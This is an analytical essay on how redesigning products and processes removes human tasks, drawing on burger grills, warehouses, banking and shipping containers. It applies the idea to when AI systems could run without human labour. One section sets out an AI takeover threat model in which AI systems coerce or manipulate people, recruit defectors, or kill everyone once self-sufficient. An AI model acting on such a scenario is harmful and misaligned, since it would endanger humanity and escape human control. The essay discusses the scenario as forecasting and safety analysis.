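# Designing hard human tasks out of production instead of automating them

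## The question and the ideas it rests on

Automation removes human work from production by having a machine take over a task that a person used to do. Redesigning the product or the process can also remove human work, by eliminating the task so that neither a person nor a machine has to do it.

Fast-food kitchens have examples of each. In March 2018 a robot called Flippy began cooking hamburgers during the lunch shift at a CaliBurger restaurant in Pasadena, California. Digital Trends' *Flippy the burger-flipping robot is now working alongside humans at CaliBurger* describes a six-axis robotic arm with a spatula, which turns the patties, takes them off the grill when they are ready and puts them on buns. Miso Robotics, which built it, mounted the arm on a wheeled cart that could stand in front of a grill or a fryer. According to a statement in The Robot Report, the idea was to improve food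 quality and safety "without requiring a major kitchen redesign".

The alternative is to change the grill. A traditional flat-top heats the meat only from below, so somebody has to turn the patty over to cook the other side. A two-sided or "clamshell" grill has a second hot plate that closes on the patty from above, so both sides cook at once. Taylor's *5 Reasons QSRs Are Switching to Two-Sided Grills* (2026), a manufacturer's sales page, recommends the design to restaurants for its speed and consistency, and McDonald's cooks its burgers this way, according to Mashed's *McDonald's Is Raising Its Burger Game*. A robot that flips burgers has to find each patty and get a spatula under it, but a clamshell grill does not have to do either because the burgers no longer need flipping. The redesign removes only that step, and somebody still has to put the meat on the grill.

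Turning a burger is easy for people, and it mattered little which solution a restaurant chose. The choice matters more for harder work. If engineers can often design a difficult task out of a process, then how hard it is to build a machine for that task is a poor guide to how long the process will need people. The question is how often engineers have done this, under what conditions, and whether the same approach could end AI systems' dependence on human labour sooner than a list of the tasks humans now do would suggest.

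### Tasks, recipes and weakest links

A *task*, or step, is one identifiable piece of work within a process, described in enough detail to say who or what does it. "Cook the burger" is a task in both kitchens, and at that level of description the clamshell grill changed only the equipment. "Turn the patty" is a task in only one of them. The more narrowly an observer describes tasks, the more of them the observer will see disappear.

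A *recipe* is a complete set of tasks that together yield a given product or service. One product, such as a hamburger, can have several recipes. Paul Romer, writing for Econlib, compared production to cooking and argued that growth comes from better recipes, not just from more cooking with the old ones. *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues, 1998) uses the term more technically, for the complete description of the engineering process behind a product.

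A *task list* is an inventory of the human tasks in today's process, which people use to judge how close machines are to replacing human workers. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark that scores AI models on realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs, applies the same idea to the whole economy. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* calls this approach fundamentally flawed. AI models matched industry experts on GDPval soon after its release, but the economic effects remained muted. A list can evidently make machines look closer to replacing people than they are, for instance by leaving out work that nobody thought to write down. It can also make them look further away, because it may include steps that a redesigned process would not need.

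The *weakest link* is the task that limits the whole output because the other tasks cannot make up for it. KABC's *CaliBurger has robot flipping burgers at Pasadena restaurant* (2018) reported that Flippy could turn out as many as 300 burgers an hour, but that a human colleague had to fill the grill with raw patties and a person would also add the extras once the meat was on the bun. If the person at the buns can finish 80 burgers an hour, the kitchen can sell only 80. A robot twice as fast would not raise output, because extra patties cannot replace lettuce and sauce. Hiring a second person for the buns would help until another step became the slowest. This result depends entirely on the tasks being unable to make up for one another. In a business where they could, doing one task badly would reduce output only a little.

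Economists trace the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In current debates it is the main economic reason for expecting AI to change the world slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build it into a formal model of growth and conclude that even when machines do most tasks, the tasks left to slowly improving human labour hold output back. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so even free and unlimited software would enlarge the total only modestly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives another example from Charles Jones's work. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, total output would rise by 19%, a large gain but not explosive growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I.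 and Our Economic Future*, argues that automation has to remove the vast majority of the weak links before growth can speed up.

### AI that needs no people

The same reasoning applies to the production of AI itself. AI models run on chips in data centres, and both depend on a long chain of human work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, has asked what it would take for that dependence to end. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an essay she published that January in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, offers a milestone to replace "artificial general intelligence", a term she tries to avoid because people can stretch it to mean almost anything. The milestone is a completely self-sufficient AI population, which she defines as a set of AI systems and supporting physical infrastructure that could go on copying itself without limit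 even if all humans died at once. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

This is a demanding standard. The systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings around the chips just to avoid powering down. To grow, they might at first fit more copies onto existing hardware by making their own code more efficient, but Cotra expects such savings to run out. They would then need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, put up buildings for the chips and construct new power sources. Over a longer period, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that became scarce.

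Self-sufficiency in this sense depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI system might be able to run power plants through robots while people still ran them. If those people died, the system could fail before it had built the robots it needed. Cotra regards this as a merit of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers to automate their operations as soon as they can, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. Anyone who expects a longer delay disagrees with her about the future, and vaguer milestones tend to hide that disagreement.

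In a later 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures the distance by how much a sector's output would fall if all the people in it stopped work. She argues that in every major sector the answer is, and always has been, 100%. Modern farms have combine harvesters, but without people the harvesters would stand idle and everybody would starve. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which the loss first drops below 100%, when machines can just barely keep production going alone. Taking away the machines would also be disastrous (she guesses that yields would fall by well over 90%), because people and machines each do things that the other cannot. Her figure of 100% is what one would expect if people still do at least one indispensable task in each sector, but it doesn't distinguish a sector with three such tasks from one with three thousand.

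### Why it matters for AI takeover

Cotra's professional interest is AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems with goals at odds with human ones could seize control of the world. In the most extreme version, they kill everyone. An AI that still needed people to run mines, power plants and chip factories would harm itself by killing them, since its hardware would soon stop working and nobody would replace it. An AI that meant to survive would therefore have to become self-sufficient before deliberately causing human extinction. Researchers at RAND, an American institute best known for its work on national security, identified a similar condition when they studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, a pandemic or geoengineering. According to The Sociable's summary, the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers is one of four things an AI would need in all three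 scenarios.

This protection is limited. Cotra points out that AI systems could plausibly take over and keep control while still relying on people for key physical tasks, and that they might manipulate or coerce some people into building what the systems lacked, perhaps in secret. Humanity would survive such a takeover but be subordinate. She concludes that nobody should put off safety measures until a self-sufficient AI population obviously exists. She also expects a period before then when robots are widely used, people still do odd jobs, and it is hard to tell how replaceable those people are.

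### Two forecasts and a missing map

In her essay, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Later in 2026, she defended the ten-year figure in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee expects it to take much longer, with a median estimate of 50 years. He gives less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

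Lee's case rests mostly on experience with physical machines. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university campus where small wheeled robots delivered lunches, and he wrote then that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though he knows of no major hardware breakthrough they needed. He suspects that maintenance costs and thin margins have held them back. He thinks humanoid robots are much further behind, because their hands are far cruder than human ones and they break down too soon. Even after somebody builds a prototype with all the relevant human abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable machines. He adds that much industrial knowledge exists only in people's heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished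 but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

Cotra thinks that the robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do, and brains are what AI companies are improving fastest. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, so better software would have bodies to run. She expects companies to train AI systems on the knowledge in people's heads because that would be profitable, and she expects more capable systems to work out the rest by trial and error. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that she wrote in March 2026 that she had underestimated AI capabilities in her January predictions, some of which were already starting to come true. This gives her view of software some support but does little to answer Lee, whose doubts are mainly about hands, repairs and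 the time it takes to build factories.

Much of their disagreement is about the last few per cent of the work. Lee expects firms to keep buying specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job and to hire people to do the rest, such as carrying the parts over or fixing the machine when it jams. The remaining work can require a great many people because it is spread across many places. If a material comes from one mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine. This is a weakest-link argument, although Lee does not use the term. Cotra finds it plausible that a future AI civilisation could need only thousands of people, alongside millions of robots. Lee does not, and when she raised the possibility he spoke of tens of millions of people.

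Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to replace that guess with a count. She asks for a detailed map of the AI production stack, from power generation to the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, showing what people and machines each do at every stage. Researchers could then track the number of indispensable people over time. That number matters for takeover scenarios well before it reaches zero. A million workers are hard to coerce or recruit, but if only a few thousand or a few hundred are needed, a small group of willing defectors might be enough.

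Such a map would be useful, but it would describe only today's recipe. The economic models share this limitation. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks, each of which "must be something that has always been done". In one of their examples, farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, but in the model somebody or something always tills. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply that predicts far faster growth, notes the assumption but argues mainly that general-purpose robots will master the necessary tasks by about 2030. Cotra and Lee also spend most of their conversation on how soon machines could do what people do now, though both briefly allow for stranger technologies or redesigned equipment.

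When hamburger kitchens used flat-top grills, a list of their human tasks would have included turning the patties. Anyone using that list to forecast when kitchens could do without this labour would have tracked the progress of robot arms, and the forecast would have failed in every restaurant that bought a grill that made turning unnecessary. The number of people AI systems need could fall in the same way, through a redesign that removes tasks no machine can do. It could also fall by less than expected if the redesign creates new tasks for people.

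## How bypassing a task differs from automating it or moving it

A firm can stop employing people to do a task in several ways. In *automation*, a machine takes over the task. In a *bypass*, a redesign leaves neither a person nor a machine doing the task, but customers still get the product or service. The hamburger kitchens used both. In *relocation*, a redesign leaves people still doing the task, but at another place or stage, or as customers. Makers of flat-pack furniture, for example, need few assemblers because buyers put the shelves together at home.

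A task has usually been bypassed if the step no longer happens anywhere, automated if a machine now does it, and moved if a person now does it somewhere else. Telling these apart requires looking at suppliers and customers too, because a firm's own payroll can shrink in the same way in all three cases.

The differences matter for forecasting. A bypass, unlike automation, does not have to wait for a machine that can do the task, though engineers may never find a design that works without the task. Moving a task, for example from an employee to a customer, can save a firm a great deal of money, but the process still needs people, so the move brings AI systems no closer to self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense.

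*Simplifying the surroundings*, which economists call environmental control, means changing the workplace or the materials so that a limited machine can do the task. It usually leads to automation, since the step still happens and a machine does it, but the machine can be much less capable than the person it replaces. It is easily confused with a bypass because both can end the need for human labour years before any machine could do the task under the old conditions.

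### Changing the surroundings to suit the machine

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would one day manage the corporation, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described two ways to make a machine or an organism effective in a complex and changing environment. One is to give it mechanisms that let it respond flexibly, and the other is to simplify and stabilise the environment. Langlois (2002) returned to the essay in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*.

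Langlois illustrates this with the crossing of North America. The first western explorers walked and climbed, relying on the flexibility of human legs. A steam locomotive can do neither, so the railway companies laid tracks, which reduced the variation in the terrain almost to zero and removed the need for a machine that could climb.

Simon also predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to perform every human function in an organisation, although he thought eyes, hands and legs were much further from replacement than the brain. He added that this would not determine how firms used the machines. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, he expected firms to employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. His deadline passed without such machines,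 but his point about the environment doesn't depend on that prediction.

Langlois claims more broadly that building a machine to take over several tasks typically involves redesigning the work, often radically, so the result may look little like a robotic version of what people did. In one of his examples, nineteenth-century cottagers in Jönköping, Sweden, divided the work of making matches among themselves, from cutting the wood to gluing the boxes and coating the tips with chemicals. In 1870 a local factory hired the inventor Alexander Lagerman, whose machines combined many of these tasks, often in a very different sequence.

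According to Langlois, changing an environment so that it requires less flexibility is almost always cheaper than building a machine that can adapt to a complex one. He concluded that building machines that do a few things well would continue to make economic sense. General-purpose AI models have since made that conclusion less convincing for office work, but it still describes most industrial machinery.

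A production line that gains speed by removing variation also becomes more vulnerable to whatever variation is left. Machines can handle known possibilities, such as square, round and triangular pegs, but firms keep people nearby for events that nobody foresaw. Somebody also has to lay and repair the tracks. Simplifying the surroundings therefore tends to leave *residual tasks*, the human work that remains after a firm has automated or redesigned a process, and can add new tasks.

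In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) explains why engineers need such methods. The paradox, named after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is that people know more than they can tell. To program a computer in the traditional way, somebody has to understand every step of a task and write it down, which is easy for multiplication but very hard for organising a closet. Machine learning is one way round the problem, because the system infers the rules from human examples. Environmental control is another, and Autor's example is the warehouse robots of Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012 for $775 million, according to The Independent.

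In a conventional warehouse, workers walk the aisles to take items off the shelves, while Kiva's design brings the shelves to the workers. GeekWire describes Hercules, a long-serving Amazon robot of this type, as moving entire shelving units to people so that they walk less and pick faster. Carrying a standard shelf across a flat, orderly floor takes much less skill than finding a toothbrush behind a box of batteries. The goods still have to get from storage to the person who picks them, and a machine now moves them, so Kiva's robots automated the transport in simplified surroundings but did not automate the picking.

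People were still doing much of that work in 2025. In November, Fortune (2025) named picking and stowing (putting new stock on the shelves) as two of the most common human roles in Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan robot, which has a sense of touch, can do much of both and can call on a person when it cannot move something. At warehouses in Spokane and Hamburg, Amazon uses Vulcan for the top rows, about eight feet up, and for items just above the floor. According to another Fortune (2025) report, from May, this lets employees spend more time working between shoulder and mid-thigh height, where they stretch and bend least.

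BTW Media reports a trial in which Vulcan succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts to take out an item. But it completed only about 71.5% of the 6,561 requests it received, because the system put some off at the planning stage. Amazon does need fewer people in each warehouse than before. Silicon Canals cites an average of about 670 workers per warehouse in 2025, the lowest in 16 years.

Amazon is also still changing the robots' surroundings. According to Atoms Frontier's June 2026 newsletter article *The Box Does Half the Picking*, the company is standardising stowing, picking and carrying around a single object. It plans to have STARK, a robot that lifts and carries full storage boxes, in 15 European sites by 2027, and to put Vulcan in more European buildings. If this works, robots could do more of the handling even if they never match a human hand.

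### Removing the work instead of speeding it up

In *Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate* (1990), the management consultant Michael Hammer complained that American companies were using computers to speed up old procedures, most of which had taken their present form in the 1950s. He wanted companies to question whether they needed the work at all.

His main example is the accounts payable department at Ford, which employed more than 500 people in North America in the early 1980s. Whenever Ford bought parts, the department received a copy of the purchase order, a document confirming that the goods had arrived, and the supplier's invoice. A clerk had to match 14 items of data across the three documents before Ford could pay. The clerks spent most of their time on cases where the documents didn't match.

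Ford's managers first planned to streamline the work in accounts payable and install new computer systems, which they thought would cut the staff by about 20%. Then they looked at Mazda, whose accounts payable department had five people. Even after adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, they calculated that their own department was five times as large as it should be. Ford then did away with invoices. The purchasing department entered each order in a database, and a clerk at the receiving dock checked arriving goods against it and accepted them if they matched an order. The computer then matched three items of data and prepared the cheque. Where Ford introduced this process, it cut the staff by 75%.

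The three questions have different answers for different parts of this redesign. By eliminating the invoice, Ford bypassed the step of comparing it with the order, along with the disputes that step caused. Somebody still has to establish that the right goods have arrived, but part of that work moved to the clerk at the dock and the computer took over the rest. Outside Ford, at least one supplier still printed invoices because it needed them for its own accounts, then threw them away.

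Hammer advised companies on such redesigns for a living, and he chose successful cases. His article is good evidence that a large bypass is possible, but we can learn little from it about how often one works. *How Mobil shed the paper‐work hassle*, a case study of Mobil Oil Australia, found that the company, like Ford, largely eliminated invoices and invoice processing. It did this long after installing a standard business software system, which suggests that computerising the department had not been enough to remove the step.

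At the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, a policy application could go through as many as 30 steps, involving 19 people in five departments, and typically took between 5 and 25 days. Most of that time was spent passing information between departments. Another insurer estimated that an application spent 22 days in its system while people worked on it for just 17 minutes. Mutual Benefit Life gave each application to a single case manager, with software to help with the parts that had needed specialists. This bypassed most of the handovers, although somebody still had to assess the risk. The average time fell to between two and five days.

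Hammer also praises an electronics manufacturer that got its customers to make simple repairs themselves. The customers kept spare parts on site and telephoned a diagnostician, who told them which part to replace and how. This saved the manufacturer many visits by technicians, but people still had to make the repairs. The manufacturer had moved the task to its customers, although Hammer presents this as an example of the same general method as Ford's.

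Hammer recommended asking what a procedure was for before studying how it worked, in order to find steps a company could do without. One insurance company's regional offices had long sent reports to head office, where staff filed them and never used them. The company could stop producing these reports without first automating the work of writing them.

### Cash machines and mobile banking

Banks first automated part of the teller's job and later removed much of the reason for visiting a teller. Conversable Economist (2015) dates the first American cash machine to 1969, at a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island. The number of machines grew slowly in the 1970s but reached about 100,000 by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015. This is automation because the machine hands over money as a teller did, often in the same building, although the customer keys in the request.

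The number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan, although many people had expected the job to disappear. The usual explanation, given by Schickling (2026) in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, is that each branch needed somewhat fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. If every branch needs a third fewer tellers, opening 50% more branches keeps the total unchanged. The national trend was easy to misjudge, and as late as 2002 Langlois wrote that automated tellers had reduced the number of human ones.

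This explanation probably overstates the machines' role. Schickling describes teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. If he and the University of Michigan are both right, most of the growth came in the 1970s, when cash machines were still rare. Over the same decades, American states relaxed their long-standing limits on where banks could open branches, and in 1994 Congress allowed banks to open branches across state lines. Banks would therefore have opened some of the new branches even without cash machines. Those branches would then have needed more tellers, so the machines may have eliminated more jobs than the stable total suggests.

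According to The Algorithmic Bridge's summary of *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026), cash machines automated tasks within branch banking, but branch banking survived, and so did the tellers. The iPhone then let customers bank without a branch. Schickling makes a similar argument, and reports that the share of bank customers who called branches their primary banking channel fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025, and that teller employment fell as well.

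Mobile banking bypasses the trip to a bank, because neither the customer nor a machine makes the trip. Schickling describes this as automation, saying that mobile banking "largely automated the entire trip to a bank". Other parts of the same transaction changed in other ways, as depositing a paper cheque by phone shows.

| Step in depositing a cheque | Does it still happen? | Who or what does it, and where? | Kind of change |
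|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to the branch | No | | Bypass |
| Present the cheque and enter the deposit | Yes | The customer, at home, with a phone camera | Relocation |
| Read the amount | Yes | Software | Automation |
| Carry the paper to the bank that pays it | No | | Bypass |

Oks counts 332,000 tellers in 2010, far fewer than the University of Michigan's 600,000, because he includes only those who worked full time. Taking the starting point from one series and the end point from the other would badly misstate the size of the decline.

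His causal claim is too narrow. The first iPhone went on sale in 2007, and by Schickling's figures almost two-thirds of customers already did most of their banking outside branches that year. They could use cash machines, telephones and websites. New laws also mattered. Schickling credits an act of 2000 that gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as ink, and Brookings, a research institute in Washington, points to the Check 21 Act of 2003, which made it possible to deposit cheques by phone. The timing is also hard to interpret, because smartphones spread after the 2008 financial crisis, when banks were merging and closing branches to save money. Some tellers would have lost their jobs even if customers had kept coming. Brookings has even argued that tellers survived mobile banking, unlike travel agents, who lost more than 210,000 of almost 270,000 jobs once people could book their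 own trips online.

Vigna (2026), in *It's official (sort of): the bank branch is back*, reported in August that American banks had opened more branches than they closed for three quarters, though only slightly. In the first quarter of 2026, they opened 267 and closed 217, according to The Coast News' *San Diego Seniors Turning To Digital Finance As Banking Options Shift* (2026). But in the European Union, the number of branches fell by 2.62% in 2025, according to Philenews' *Οι τράπεζες έκλεισαν 370 καταστήματα και έφυγαν 4.634 εργαζόμενοι*, a Cypriot report on European Central Bank data.

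These objections weaken Oks's claim that the phone was the cause more than they weaken his distinction between automating a task and bypassing it. Automating tasks inside the branch left tellers with plenty to do, while banking without a visit threatened the whole job. But the phone was one of several causes. Mobile banking let customers bypass the branch for routine transactions, but they still have some reasons to visit, and Schickling describes branches as having moved from processing transactions towards managing customer relationships.

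### When the answer depends on the description

The three questions only work once somebody has defined the steps, and the wording can change the result. A washing machine automated "washing clothes", but it seems to have bypassed "scrubbing by hand", because neither a person nor a machine now rubs the cloth against a board. Part of the problem is the phrase "by hand". If a task's description includes who does it, the task disappears whenever a machine takes over, so every case of automation counts as a bypass.

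It helps to begin, as Hammer did, with what the process is for, stated as a product or service without mentioning any method, such as "clean clothes" or "a cooked hamburger". The analyst then lists the steps of the old recipe, describes each by the change it made to the materials, the goods or the customer's situation, and looks for that change in the new recipe. Scrubbing loosened the dirt, and a washing machine still loosens it, so the machine automated the step. Turning a patty put it upside down, but a clamshell grill cooks both sides without doing that, so the grill bypassed the step.

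By the same procedure, Kiva automated the warehouse pickers' walk rather than bypassing it. Nobody walks to the shelf any more, but the purpose of the walk was to bring the worker and the goods together, and a robot now does that by moving the shelf. At Ford, by contrast, a clerk used to reconcile the invoice with the order, and no person or machine does that now.

It is sometimes unclear whether a technology automates a task or bypasses it. Film laboratories used chemicals to turn the faint trace that light left on film into a visible picture, while a digital camera's processor produces the picture from electrical signals. Whether the camera automates developing photographs or bypasses it depends on how similar two processes must be to count as the same step, and there is no obvious threshold.

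People can also disagree about what a service is for. The Coast News reports that older people who relied on nearby in-person service are bearing much of the inconvenience of bank branch closures. Phones let customers move money without visiting a branch. But if a bank's service also includes help from somebody across a counter, these customers have lost part of it, whereas a bypass requires the service to continue.

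Whether a task counts as bypassed also depends on how much of the production process one examines. Dockers don't handle the individual goods in a shipping container, but somebody may have packed them inland. A factory that makes several components as a single part no longer has to join them, though it may need a more complicated mould. Someone who looks only at the dock or the assembly line will therefore count too many bypasses. That narrow view may be good enough for a manager who wants to cut one department's costs. But finding out whether AI systems could do without people requires following the work through the whole supply chain, including the making and repair of any equipment that made the step unnecessary.

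## Containerization and the end of loose cargo on the docks

Until the mid-1950s, most manufactured goods sent by sea travelled as loose, or "break-bulk", cargo, which gangs of dockworkers loaded piece by piece. The shipping container, a large metal box that can travel by truck, train and ship without anybody handling the goods inside, ended most of this work. Shipping lines adopted it without a machine that could do what the gangs did. But somebody still has to fill and empty the containers, so any estimate of the labour saved has to carefully separate work that disappeared from work that only left the waterfront.

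### How a gang loaded a mixed cargo

Francis Ebel described the old system in the National Research Council's *Case Studies in Maritime Innovation* (1978). A manufacturer loaded goods onto a truck or railway wagon and sent them to the port, where dockworkers unloaded them into a shed on the pier. When the ship arrived, a gang moved them from the shed into the hold. Workers at the destination port did the same in reverse. Pallets were becoming more common, but workers still loaded and stowed most packages one at a time.

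Planning where to stow the cargo took great skill. A hold usually contained several customers' shipments, so the gang wedged them apart with loose timber, laid temporary floors over some and built partitions between others. All the levels of a hold opened onto the same hatch, and goods for an early port could easily end up underneath goods for a later one. Levinson (2012), in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, adds that dockworkers had to work out how to load each vessel so that it would stay stable at sea.

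The ships made loose cargo harder to stow. Their designers gave the roomy middle of the hull to the engines, the bridge and the crew, and cargo went into the remaining space. The decks curved, the hatches were small, and pillars and brackets stuck out into the cargo spaces.

The cargo was just as irregular. In 1932 the US Department of Labor defined general cargo as "a large number of heterogeneous commodities in an endless variety of containers", meaning barrels, bales, sacks and crates. Ebel points out that mechanization implies a standard article or a repeated operation, and general cargo involved neither. A machine that replaced the gang would have had to grip every kind of package and fit each one into an awkward space, where the right position depended on the cargo still to be loaded.

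Machines worked well when the cargo was uniform. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Manpower Utilization* (1964), a study of the ports of Houston and Galveston, found that handling sugar in bulk took only about a third as many workers as handling it in bags. The gains were smaller for mixed cargo. According to a local labour history from the University of Washington, the armed forces brought forklifts to the docks at Tacoma during the Second World War, which made it practical to use pallet boards widely. The forklifts moved goods between the warehouse and the ship, but people still had to stow the cargo.

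American longshore labour costs rose by 118% between 1947 and 1959, while productivity fell. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2013) reports that ships often spent two-thirds of their productive time in port. Ebel puts port costs on some routes at 60% or more of the total shipping cost. One response was to study the gangs more closely. The National Research Council's *Cargo Ship Loading* analysed loading in several American ports and looked for gains within the existing break-bulk system, which it found to be working below its capability.

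### What happened to each step

Malcom McLean, who owned a large trucking company in North Carolina, wanted to keep his freight out of East Coast highway traffic. In April 1956 his converted tanker, the Ideal-X, carried 58 boxes the size of truck trailers from Newark to Houston.

Others had used boxes before McLean. American, British and French railways had experimented with them before the war, and the US Army shipped supplies in a smaller steel box called the Conex. Early commercial attempts went badly because the ships did not suit the boxes, and dockworkers often damaged them while hoisting them aboard or pushing them sideways into the corners of the hold. McLean had a metal frame built on the ship's deck so that a crane could lower each box straight into place.

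How much handling a container eliminates depends on whether one customer can fill it. On the simplest version of Ebel's old route, people handled each package six times: onto a truck, off it at the pier, into the ship, out of the ship, onto another truck and off again at the destination. With a full container, only the first and last of these remain, because the sender packs the container and the receiver empties it. The sender always had to load a vehicle, so packing the container largely replaces an old task. Real journeys could be more complicated, and in 1970 the trade journal Containerisation International claimed that containers could eliminate as many as 12 separate handlings.

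Containerization helps a sender much less if they have too few goods to fill a container. According to *Containers and globalisation* (Cosar and Demir, 2017), such a customer has to pay a freight forwarder to store the goods and combine them with other people's. The package is still handled six times: onto a truck, off it at the forwarder's warehouse, into the container, out of it at another warehouse, onto a second truck and off again. The work of fitting mixed cargo together has moved from ships to containers in warehouses. It is easier there because a container has a flat floor and straight sides, and an expensive ship no longer has to wait while people do it.

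| Work on the old dock | What happens with containers | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Unload packages into the pier shed and reload them at the far end | For a full container, nobody does it | Bypass |
| Fit goods into the hold, full loads | The sender packs the box, as it once packed a truck | Bypass |
| Fit goods into the hold, part loads | Warehouse workers combine several customers' goods in a box | Relocation |
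| Attach each load to the crane | A frame under the crane grips the box by its corners | Automation |
| Plan the loading and check the cargo | Office workers do it with computers | Part automation, part relocation |
| Store goods and repair dock equipment | Workers do it at sites further inland | Relocation |
| Secure the cargo for the voyage | Dockworkers lash the containers to the ship | Residual task |

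The frame in the fourth row is a spreader bar. The Objective Standard says it spans the length of a container and lets the crane operator attach or release the corner hooks with a switch. Before McLean's company had this device, longshoremen had to climb to each corner and attach chains by hand. The container had created that task, and an ordinary machine could remove it because every container had its corners in the same place.

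Containers also changed how a ship's load is planned. *The Box That Changed Our Lives* (2008), an article from INFORMS, an association of operations researchers, describes how algorithms decide in advance which vehicle will collect the container in a particular slot and when it should be on the dock. Software can do this because it only has to arrange numbered boxes in numbered places, rather than bales and barrels in an irregular hold.

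### Where the famous numbers come from

Accounts of the container often say that it cut the cost of loading a ship from $5.83 a ton to 16 cents. According to The New York Review of Books, loading loose cargo on a medium-sized ship cost $5.83 a ton in 1956, while loading the Ideal-X cost 15.8 cents a ton, a ratio of about 37 to one.

McLean's own company produced the lower figure. In an interview for BackStory's *Inside the Box*, Levinson says that McLean did the calculations after the first voyage and used them to convince people that the technology's time had come. The calculations may well be accurate, but McLean was promoting the technology, and they cover only the loading of one small ship on one route. If port costs were 60% of the total cost of shipping and all of them had fallen as steeply, that total would still have fallen by less than 60%.

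Bernhofen and colleagues report that dock labour handled 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 and 30 tons an hour in 1970–71, almost 18 times as much. The figures come from a 1972 study by the consultants McKinsey of the first five years of containers in Britain and Western Europe, and the higher one applies to terminals built specially for containers. They are good evidence of what the new method could do at a modern terminal, but they do not show how much a whole port improved. They also count only dock labour, which leaves out anyone who packed a container somewhere else.

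Port-wide figures are much lower. *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* (Bridgman, 2021) reports that tons handled per hour of work in New York and New Jersey rose by only 38% between 1966 and 1970. By 1975 they had risen by 136%. Only 31% of the port's general cargo travelled in containers in 1970, so most of its gangs were still handling loose cargo. On the Pacific coast, *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) reports a rise from 0.84 tons an hour in 1960 to 4.7 in 1977. Some of that 5.6-fold gain came from looser work rules and better handling of non-containerized cargo.

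### Ten years to cross the Atlantic

Regular container services across the Atlantic began a decade after the Ideal-X, because containers are of little use without suitable ships, cranes and ports. *The Container That Changed the World* (New York Times, 2006) lists stronger wharves, rail and road connections, storage yards and new union deals among the things ports had to provide.

McLean first had to meet legal requirements. American regulators treated trucks, trains and ships as separate industries, and to comply with the antitrust rules of the time he sold the trucking firm he had spent 20 years building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Gamble That Changed the World*. He also needed approval from the Coast Guard, the American Bureau of Shipping and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucking. Truck and rail companies pressed the regulators to ban the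 experiment.

In 1957 and 1958 his shipping line, later called Sea-Land, converted six cargo ships to carry 226 containers each, with cranes on board. A dispute with dockworkers in San Juan then delayed its Puerto Rico service by several months. The first crane built specifically for containers began operating on a dock in January 1959. It could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or about 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times the average for a gang of dockworkers. Matson, which sailed between the West Coast and Hawaii, put its first full container ship into service in 1960.

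These companies' boxes did not match. McLean's were 35 feet long, the most that truck rules then allowed, while Matson chose 24 feet after studying its trade and the West Coast's highway requirements. In 1961 the Federal Maritime Board settled on boxes 8 feet wide, 8 feet high, and 10, 20, 30 or 40 feet long, and announced that only ships designed for those sizes could receive construction subsidies. The International Organization for Standardization adopted the same lengths in 1964, with a few smaller sizes that Europeans wanted. In 1965 it agreed on how strong a box had to be and how cranes would lift it. These standards let a crane in one country grip the corner fittings of a container from another. Levinson describes years of meetings in smoke-filled rooms, including arguments about the thickness of a container's end wall.

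Even with standards, dockworkers could refuse to handle containers. In 1961 the Grace Line tried the first large container service in foreign trade, using two converted ships in the Caribbean. Dockworkers in Venezuela refused to touch the containers, and the venture failed. The failure discouraged other companies for some time.

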